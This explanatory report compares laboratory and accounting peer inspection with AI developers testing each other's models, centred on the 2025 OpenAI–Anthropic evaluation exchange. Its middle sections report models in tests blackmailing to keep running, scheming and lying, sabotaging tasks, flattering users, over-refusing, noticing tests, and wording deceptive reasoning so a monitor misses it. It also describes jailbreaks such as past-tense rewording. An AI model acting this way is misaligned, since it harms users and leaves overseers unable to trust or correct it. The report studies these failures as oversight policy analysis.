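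The federal inspectors seem to have taken the peer reviews seriously, since they started with the firms that had done badly in them. They found more weaknesses at those firms, which supports the peer reviewers' findings, although inspectors who had read a bad review may also have looked harder.

The PCAOB's inspectors also prompted a disagreement over expertise, much like the one over CAP's volunteers. Palmrose, another accounting researcher, argued in 2006 that the PCAOB had given up the current knowledge of practising auditors in return for inspectors who looked more independent. Its inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice, but they no longer audited companies.

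Eighty-six audit firms publicly disputed the federal inspectors' findings, whereas Hilary and Lennox found no firm that disputed a peer review. The peer reviewers, who were practising auditors, may have been more accurate, or they may have settled disagreements privately and softened the report before publishing it. The accounting data don't show which explanation is right.

The accounting studies were possible only because reviewers' opinions were public, so researchers could compare them with what happened next. A reviewer who praised a bad firm also risked embarrassment if that firm later failed. CAP's deficiency lists are confidential, so neither patients nor researchers can check whether rivals cite more faults than friends do. CAP could let researchers check this without naming any laboratory if it released, for each inspection, the number of deficiencies cited, the team's distance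 from the laboratory and whether the two competed.

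## What happened when AI developers tested each other's models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried cross-developer evaluation in June and July 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. CAP keeps inspection findings confidential, but these two public reports name each model and describe its faults.

### What an alignment evaluation is

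The models are large computer programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They answer users' requests and can carry out multi-step tasks if connected to other software. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, especially when it has an opportunity or incentive to do otherwise.

Testers write a fictional situation, run the model through it many times because its responses vary, and count how often it misbehaves. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model can get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The testers then check whether the model breaks its promise when using the tool would bring a much better result. Another AI model often grades the responses because there are too many for people to read.

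The nearest laboratory equivalent to these AI tests is proficiency testing. But a potassium sample has a correct value, whereas AI testers must decide for themselves what counts as a lie or a harmful answer. Both kinds of test give misleading results if the laboratory or model treats them differently from ordinary work. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

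### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with its testing tools, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. All the models tested were already available to the public, so the exercise came too late to prevent the release of a faulty one.

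OpenAI (2025) reports that its staff accessed the Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' own software uses. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model and would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the habits they had learned in training, such as refusing dangerous requests, which were part of what the companies were testing.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
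|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main behaviours | Following the right instructions, resisting tricks, inventing facts, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Main methods | Sets of difficult prompts and 13 simulated tasks | Conversations run by Claude-based agents and hand-built scenarios |

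Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Some of the models, including o3, o4-mini and both Claude models, can write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI usually left this feature on for Claude and sometimes repeated a test with it off.

### What OpenAI found in the Claude models

The Claude models did best at following instructions in the right order of priority, in which a developer's standing instructions normally outrank a user's request. OpenAI hid a password in the standing instructions and had simulated users try to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini, but they sometimes failed in odd ways. Opus 4 once recognised the trick, wrote that it should not reveal the password, and then quoted the password while explaining why.

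The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions. Rewriting a question in the past tense worked particularly well on Claude. A model might refuse to list effective ways to promote racism, but it would list them when asked what had worked "in the past".

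When OpenAI's staff read the failed responses, they concluded that most of the apparent gap came from errors by the automatic grader. In one example, a prejudiced landlord asked how to turn tenants away without breaking anti-discrimination law. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully and apply the same criteria to everyone.

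Such grading errors had a larger effect on OpenAI's main score because it covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. If that tenth was the 120 worst-scoring responses out of 1,200, then 30 safe answers that the grader wrongly gave the worst score would be 2.5 percent of all responses but a quarter of those in the main score.

OpenAI tested the models' factual recall by switching off web browsing and asking about real people and other hard-to-remember facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. On the questions about people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more. On the other set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

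Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and another answers all 100, and each gets half of its answers right. The first gives 15 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, while the second gives 50 of each. Which model is safer depends on whether the user will check the answers. OpenAI preferred a refusal to a wrong answer, but thought Claude refused often enough to be less useful.

The scheming tests checked whether models took a forbidden action or lied about it afterwards. OpenAI designed 13 simulated tasks with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and ran each model through every task 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest overall rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini was similarly weak. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's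 AI Safety Test?* puts the average scheming rate below 25 percent for every model.

OpenAI noticed a difference in the models' written reasoning that the average rates did not show. When o3 was going to deceive, it usually wrote plainly that it would. Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying even while preparing a misleading explanation, which would make its deception harder for a monitor to catch. Both models also sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test.

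### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, relied more on long conversations. Claude-based agents generated thousands of them, many set in unusual circumstances. A separate agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic's staff also wrote scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

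Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, but had serious criticism of OpenAI's other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. These were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users who wanted to make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, and they often complied after little more than a direct request.

All the models showed some sycophancy, which Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) defines as pleasing or agreeing with users too much, even when the users are wrong or dangerous. In the worst cases, a model questioned a simulated user's paranoid beliefs but later endorsed them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. A test with only one question and one answer would have recorded only the initial objection.

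Every model would also attempt blackmail to keep itself running if a scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All of them occasionally reported large-scale crime by a fictional employer, Opus 4 slightly more than the others. Such reporting isn't obviously a fault, since people disagree about when an AI model should act on its own suspicions.

A simple ranking of the sabotage results can mislead. The Claude models succeeded most often at secretly sabotaging a task, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater skill at long tasks. After adjusting for differences in skill, Anthropic found that o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage. Anthropic also tested whether models refused too often. In extreme cases, o3 refused inappropriately about 4 percent of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1 percent.

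Overall, Anthropic was not "acutely concerned" that any of the models would commit high-stakes sabotage or escape human control. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

These reports don't suggest that either company set out to embarrass the other. Anthropic ranked a rival's model above its own, and OpenAI corrected for grading errors that had made Claude look worse. Hilary and Lennox found that competing accountants gave harsher reviews than other reviewers, but one exchange between two AI companies is too little evidence to show whether AI companies do the same. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

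### Testing an unfamiliar model

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models much better than Claude and had different access to them. For the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had searched for prompts that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI then gave those prompts to Claude. Most of the scheming tasks also came from attempts to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models scheming.

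This method makes the unfamiliar model look better than it is. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10 percent of all tricks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. Testers try 1,000 tricks on the first model and keep the 100 that work. Only about 10 of those will work on the second model, although it is just as vulnerable overall. OpenAI acknowledged that it had expected Claude to do well for this reason.

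Some of Anthropic's methods may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Most of its tests connected models to their tools through a text-based scaffold, which did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice. A model might have done badly because the scaffold was awkward to use. Some tests also required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, so the scores could have favoured answers that resembled Claude's own.

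OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Claude. It tended to misgrade answers that redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly. OpenAI found the errors because its staff read many of the responses themselves. A grader can be biased toward a familiar style without anyone noticing, much as a CAP inspector can favour the methods of their own laboratory.

Knowing one's own model can help in other ways. In another test, OpenAI told the models to tutor students in mathematics without giving away the answer, while simulated users tried to get it anyway. OpenAI knew that its models gave greater weight to a "developer message". When it put the rules there, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. A rival might never have tried the developer message and could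 have concluded that the models were easier to fool than they are in normal use.

Outside testers contributed mainly by examining different topics. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality because it gave these subjects less attention itself. But it wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, so the exercise mostly confirmed problems OpenAI already knew about.

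### How this differed from a CAP inspection

A CAP team inspects how a laboratory works, but OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's finished models. Neither report covers how the other company trained its models, monitored them in use, handled incidents or decided to release them. A company could do well in these tests and still have poor procedures, just as a laboratory can pass proficiency testing while neglecting its equipment.

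The exercise was also looser than proficiency testing, because each company brought its own tests and decided what counted as a bad result. The two companies had no shared checklist, and nobody outside them filled the role of CAP's commissioner or Accreditation Committee.

Neither company had to correct anything. OpenAI responded to the criticism largely by pointing to GPT-5, a newer model it had launched in early August, before the reports came out. It said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, invented fewer facts and resisted misuse better. Those improvements may have been real, but Anthropic did not retest for the faults as part of the exercise. A CAP laboratory would have had to send evidence that it had fixed each serious fault.

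In the same year, Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its assessment of the risks from its models for its *2025 pilot risk report*. METR could read passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and comment on whether withholding them was appropriate. This review came closer to inspecting the company, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, and METR had no power over what the company did next.

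### A second agreement that fell through

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second exchange. Neither company appears to have published another exchange by early December, and no other pair of developers appears to have completed one.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Some of the terms appear in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese financial news brief that draws on The Information. Each company would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data. These terms resemble those of 2025, so a second round would probably also have failed to examine how the companies work.

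The deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investment website. Ehsan suggests that a company's lawyers might object because testing reveals where a model fails and a rival could use the answers it collects to train a cheaper imitation. A competitor's written warning could also become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer and supports cross-testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

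None of this explains why the 2026 deal failed, but the companies had an earlier dispute over copying. In August 2025, the month they published their results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

The liability argument could also support testing. A company that expects its rival's warning to be used as evidence in court has a good reason to fix the fault before release. But the rival would need access to the model before it goes on sale, which the draft agreement did not provide.

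### One-way tests

Developers can test competitors' models without a formal exchange if they have ordinary access to them. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found problems in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

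Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program worked with another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, on a much larger comparison. They generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between conflicting principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently from one another, even when they came from the same company. The results also exposed contradictions in the written rules that one developer had set for its models.

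*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described experiments in which advanced models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The team included people from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. One-way tests like these avoid negotiating a contract, but the tester chooses the subject and timing, and has no special access unless the rival agrees.

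Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. The AI Security Institute built on it to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company, hoping models would be less likely to recognise the test. A government tester can therefore use a developer's methods without the developer's staff doing the testing.

### A planned industry body

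Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent arrangement, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that the idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and that the body would test advanced models before their developers deploy them. Testing before deployment would correct one of the main weaknesses of the 2025 exercise.

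The companies modeled their group on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US stockbrokers and answers to a federal regulator, the SEC. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies had first wanted federal oversight too. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

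The body has not published any test results. If it employs its own testers, it will resemble the inspectorate that replaced peer review in US accounting. If it borrows staff from its members, it will be more like CAP, but without a government agency like CMS to check its work.

### Outside auditors and resident evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI are also using more third-party evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about whether these evaluators are independent and whether the science is good enough. Using an outside evaluator instead of a rival developer might resolve the doubt about independence, but not the one about the science, because a grader that marks careful answers as harmful will give an independent auditor wrong results too.

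An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the first such requirement in any US state. Developers will not be able to call off the audit if their lawyers have concerns, as OpenAI and Anthropic could have called off their agreement to test each other's models. But an audit can still be weak if the developer can choose an agreeable auditor, as some accounting firms seem to have done with their peer reviewers.

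Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds, according to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026).

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. These evaluators could see much more than a rival using an API, possibly including models still in training and how staff respond to a warning. Unlike a visiting CAP team, they would also be there between formal tests.

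Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies could afford resident evaluators more easily than small competitors. But the proposal would also expose Anthropic's own work to outsiders and let the government stop some of it, neither of which OpenAI could do in 2025.

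## Which parts of the peer model would work among rival AI developers

CAP relies on inspectors who currently do the work they inspect, and it gets them by making laboratories take turns supplying them. Rival AI developers could supply inspectors too, since they employ many of the experts on advanced models. But taking turns would work much less well with a handful of companies than with thousands of laboratories, and each company would gain more than a laboratory would from a competitor's secrets or delays.

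### The case for sending rivals' staff

Soon after the 2025 exchange, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba urged AI companies to test each other's models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In a July 2026 interview, Elon Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two of access before release so they could "keep each other honest", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Under Musk's proposal, the government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a reported security problem.

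Musk repeated the idea at a conference in September. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the companies Musk wants to take part: his own xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

The best argument for having rival AI developers inspect each other is that expertise is scarce. Musk doubts that an official who does not build advanced models can tell whether one is ready for release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which supports independent auditors, also says that the pool of technical experts is small and that many of them own shares in the developers, so excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors. But Musk compared rivals only with government officials, and independent groups such as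 METR and Apollo Research also employ people who can test advanced models.

Musk also argues that developers stop seeing their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread their own work. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, 李's Chinese account of the September interview, adds that Musk worries about overfitting, where a developer improves a model's scores on particular tests without making it safer. A model would be less likely to pass by accident if several companies checked it with different tests.

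The companies could also start sooner, because they wouldn't have to wait for a law. Musk cites the precedent of the American film industry, which began rating its own films to ward off government censorship. CAP's founders had a similar motive, and their program was inspecting laboratories within about two years.

### The case against

Besides the risks of copying and lawsuits, Ehsan points out that a developer is hurt immediately when it shows a rival its model's weaknesses, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model. Two dominant companies that certified each other could also make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, while doing little to make models safer.

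As in CAP's program, an inspector might be too harsh or too lenient on a rival, but the incentives are probably stronger among AI developers. A hospital pathologist gains little if another hospital's laboratory fails its inspection, whereas an engineer with shares in one AI company could gain personally if a competitor's model came out a month late.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free from commercial influence. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for independence more generally, noting that aircraft makers, drug companies and listed companies do not have the final say on their own safety or accounts. The article is about developers that judge themselves, but its argument also applies to rivals inspecting each other, because they have a large stake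 in the result.

Independent evaluators have conflicts of interest too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers usually invite evaluators in or pay them, and so control the terms. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on the dangers of AI.

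An AI auditor would struggle to find enough clients to be financially independent. In other industries, Brundage and colleagues note, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least ten to meet the 10 percent limit and seven to meet the 15 percent limit. There may not be that many developers of the most advanced models, in which case an auditor would need other work or a looser limit. A levy on the whole industry could pay for independent auditors without making them depend on any one client, but no payment rule can remove the interest that an inspector employed by a rival developer has in their own company.

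### Two developers, three developers and a circle

CAP can choose among many laboratories of similar size, so it can easily avoid having two of them inspect each other. If there were only two AI developers, they would have to inspect each other, and each would know that the other was judging its models or soon would be.

Three developers can form a circle. A inspects B, B inspects C, and C inspects A, so no two companies inspect each other in the same round. But if each company must inspect one other and be inspected by one other, the only alternative is to reverse the circle. B then inspects A and can retaliate for whatever A wrote last time.

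The organisers could keep the same circle every round, with A inspecting B, B inspecting C and C inspecting A. B would never inspect A, but it could still retaliate in other ways, such as cutting off A's access to its products. Because A would inspect B every round, the two could also grow comfortable with each other. If C withdrew, A and B would be back to inspecting each other.

More companies would help, but less than one might expect. The table shows how likely a company is to be inspected by a particular rival it has just criticised, assuming that organisers assign inspectors at random in each round and avoid direct swaps where they can.

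| Possible arrangement | Chance in the next round | Chance at least once in five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 100% | 100% |
| Three developers | 50% | 97% |
| Five developers | 25% | 76% |
| Eight developers | 14% | 54% |
| A laboratory with 40 possible inspectors | 2.5% | 12% |

A laboratory goes through five rounds of inspection in ten years. If each major model release led to an inspection, AI developers might go through five rounds in a year or two, while the people involved still remembered who had criticised whom.

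Laboratory directors may be tempted to go easy on one another, and AI developers could be more tempted because there are so few of them. Competition might counter this, since rival accountants gave harsher reviews than other reviewers did. But those accountants chose from a much larger group of firms, so their behaviour is weak evidence about three or four AI companies that meet repeatedly.

### Agreed requirements and open questions

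CAP's volunteer inspectors and the laboratories they inspect start from the same checklist, though they may argue about borderline cases. AI auditors have no comparable checklist, and Brundage and colleagues write that no audit criteria for the most advanced systems are both universally accepted and detailed enough.

Under Musk's plan, each company would bring its own "test harness", a set of safety tests and the software to run them. This would make the tests more varied, but the companies would have no common standard for passing them. Suppose company A reports that company B's model contacts the authorities when it discovers a crime. B may reply that it considers this the right behaviour, and an outsider cannot tell whether A found a fault or merely disagrees with B.

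An inspector can more easily check whether a developer ran the tests its own policy requires, investigated its incidents, limited who could copy the model and kept its monitoring switched on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's conduct with its stated policies, the law and industry practice. This is similar to a CAP inspector checking whether a laboratory investigated a bad proficiency testing result.

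However, an experienced security auditor could probably do much of that work without working for a rival. Rivals' staff would be most useful for judging new and puzzling behaviour, where agreement on standards is weakest. CAP has a milder version of the same problem, because its volunteers' current knowledge matters most for mistakes the checklist does not yet cover.

Developers would have less to argue about if they agreed on their measures and pass marks before anyone saw the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering these in advance because it stops testers from choosing a standard to fit a conclusion. But a developer who knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, so an outside body could keep the questions from developers until the test. Companies could safely publish their test tools, as Musk suggests, only if they kept the questions private.

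### Models change faster than laboratories

A CAP certificate lasts two years, which is reasonable for a laboratory that adds a few tests a year. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. At that rate, it would release about 59 models in the two years between CAP-style inspections.

Even Musk's one or two weeks of early access would be hard to provide. If a rival spent two weeks on each of Google's four models, it would need eight weeks to test seven weeks of releases. It would have to use two teams, delay the models or test less thoroughly. At one week per model, one team would still spend four of the seven weeks on a single competitor.

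A developer can also change a model or the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose a detailed review of management and security once or twice a year, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated checks on a model's behaviour. An audit's conclusions would lapse if the conditions behind them changed.

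CAP already combines slow checks with fast ones in a simpler form, using inspections for the first and proficiency testing for the second. Peer visits would probably best suit the slow part of an AI scheme. How a company handles incidents changes more slowly than its models do, so findings about incident handling should stay useful for longer.

### What a rival would learn

A developer that inspects a competitor's model that is already on sale learns little that other customers cannot. If the model is unreleased, the inspector also learns what the competitor is about to sell and roughly how good it is. Inspecting the company itself could reveal how it trains its models, and inspectors may remember this long after they return any documents.

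Developers have so far been cautious about what they share with rivals. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats and weaknesses but not unreleased models. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 would also have excluded unreleased models.

A developer might struggle to tell whether a tester is checking its model for safety or using the model's answers to train an imitation, because both can produce thousands of varied conversations. The developer's log of every request would help, and Musk thinks it would make copying easy to spot. The temptation to copy is real. Musk testified in court that his own company, xAI, had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its model Grok, according to Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*.

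Developers worry about leaks even from reviewers who don't work for a rival. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and outside reviewers who would work inside the companies. The parties discussed having company staff watch the reviewers and barring anyone from reviewing two developers at once. A rival's employee could hardly satisfy the spirit of the second restriction, since they would return to a competing developer after the visit.

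Both companies also sought strict control over what reviewers could publish, though both had publicly promised them independence. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let reviewers say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. A developer would probably want at least as much control over a report written by a competitor. Readers would then not know whether a missing passage had contained a trade secret or an embarrassing fault.

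Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarise information too sensitive to share directly. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it. An independent auditor could do this credibly, but if a rival did it, the company could say the rival was just angry about being denied its secrets.

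*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would deliberately let competitors use a company's internal models. The main aim is to make companies invest less in models that could speed up AI research, because rivals would share the advantage. Safety testing would be another benefit. Lower investment may be good for safety, but sharing the advantage also gives each company a strong reason to refuse unless a law applies to all of them.

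### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, but for most others they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that many safety agreements would survive this test, but that fear of a lawsuit may be enough to prevent them. Felstead suggests this fear may be why the 2025 exchange covered only models already on sale.

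The antitrust risk depends on what happens after an inspection. If developer A tests developer B's model and sends B a report, they have shared safety research. But an agreement that B must hold the model back until A is satisfied gives A a say over when a competitor can sell its product. A court could see that as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

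In an antitrust suit filed on 18 September 2026, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want three times their actual losses. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The case is about the pace of development rather than testing, and the consumers may lose, but any company lawyer reading a draft inspection agreement would have to consider it.

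Congress could extend the protection in existing laws. One requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Another exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead also suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Without new rules, developers can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan, though Felstead considers this more onerous.

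CAP resolved a similar difficulty in the 1960s through a settlement with the government that left it free to set reasonable and non-discriminatory standards. An AI scheme would probably be safest if it adopted similar terms, was open to small developers, and gave no competitor the power to block another's product.

### When the model notices the inspector

Unannounced inspections give a laboratory less chance to tidy its records. Surprise is less useful when testing an AI model, because the model can recognise a test from clues in the test itself.

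OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

A rival's tests might be harder to recognise if the model has never been exposed to anything similar. But rivals know less than the developer about how customers use the model, so they may find it harder to imitate that use convincingly. Small inconsistencies, such as implausible replies from a simulated tool, can reveal the test. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

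To allow for staff being on their best behaviour, CAP inspectors read records from the previous two years. An inspector at an AI company could similarly read a sample of the model's past work for real users, including work done when it was not being tested. This would raise privacy problems and expose customers' business to a rival developer. Advance notice would also help the company, though not the model, because staff could fill in a neglected incident log the night before.

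Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they test is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the version and settings match. A laboratory could pass proficiency testing by giving the samples special treatment, and a developer could similarly pass an inspection by supplying a more cautious version of its model.

### Safeguards from CAP's experience

CAP's record suggests six safeguards. No two developers appear to have tried them together, so their likely costs and effects are inferences from laboratories.

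Mandatory training would be the easiest part of the peer model to adopt. AI inspectors would need more than CAP's half-day course, because in 2025 both companies had trouble applying their own methods to unfamiliar models. They would have to practise with the rival's recommended software and learn which findings they must report. If three companies each trained 20 employees for a five-day week, the training would take 300 working days from people whose skills are in short supply. It would make mistakes less likely, but the inspectors would still work for a competitor of the company they inspect.

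Visiting staff should report what they find and leave the decision to somebody else, as CAP's volunteers do. This limits how much a hostile or friendly team can affect the outcome. An AI scheme would need decision-makers who work for none of the developers, since a committee of rivals would have the same conflict of interest. It would also need to be quick. CAP tells laboratories to expect a decision within 50 days, and Google has released four models in seven weeks. As at CAP, the decision-makers could miss any fault that the inspectors left out of their report.

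Mixed teams could make such omissions less likely. CAP sends an experienced employee with the volunteers who inspect hospital networks. For AI, an independent organisation could employ the team leader and several members, while each specialist from a rival developer advised on one technical subject. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similarly narrow role for people who have recently left a developer, because barring them from auditing for a long time would waste scarce expertise. The independent members would need salaries high enough to keep developers from hiring them away. They would still depend on the rival's specialist for subjects they did not understand, and the specialist would still see some secrets.

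A public body should then repeat some of the inspections separately, as CMS does for CAP. Joint visits would be cheaper, but government figures for laboratories suggest that they reveal far fewer missed faults. CMS often can't tell whether a fault was present at CAP's visit, but an AI developer could keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, so the public body could test the same model. Repeating the tests would require public employees with rare skills and expose the developer's secrets to one more group. The copy also wouldn't show how the company's staff behaved at the time of the first inspection. Both teams might miss the same fault if they used similar tests.

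The public body should publish how often the peer teams missed something serious. CAP's disparity rate is already based on small samples, and an AI scheme would have even fewer inspections to count. Three developers inspected twice a year would produce at most six results a year, so it would take more than 20 years to collect as many as CMS did for CAP in 2019. A short account of each miss would be more useful than a rate, though it would cause some embarrassment and might help hackers if the fault remained. Developers could also train faults into a practice model and count how many each team found. That would measure skill sooner, but inspectors might work harder on a known exercise than when inspecting a friendly rival.

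Finally, employees need a safe way to complain to someone outside the exchange, with a ban on retaliation like CAP's. The inspected company's staff may know that a test was rigged, and a visiting inspector may know that their own employer asked for a harsher or milder report. CAP substantiated fewer than half of the complaints it received in 2004, so an AI scheme would probably also have to pay for investigating many complaints it could not substantiate. Investigators would need access to confidential material to judge the complaints. Even with the ban, a company could often guess who had complained, because only a few people may have worked on the test.
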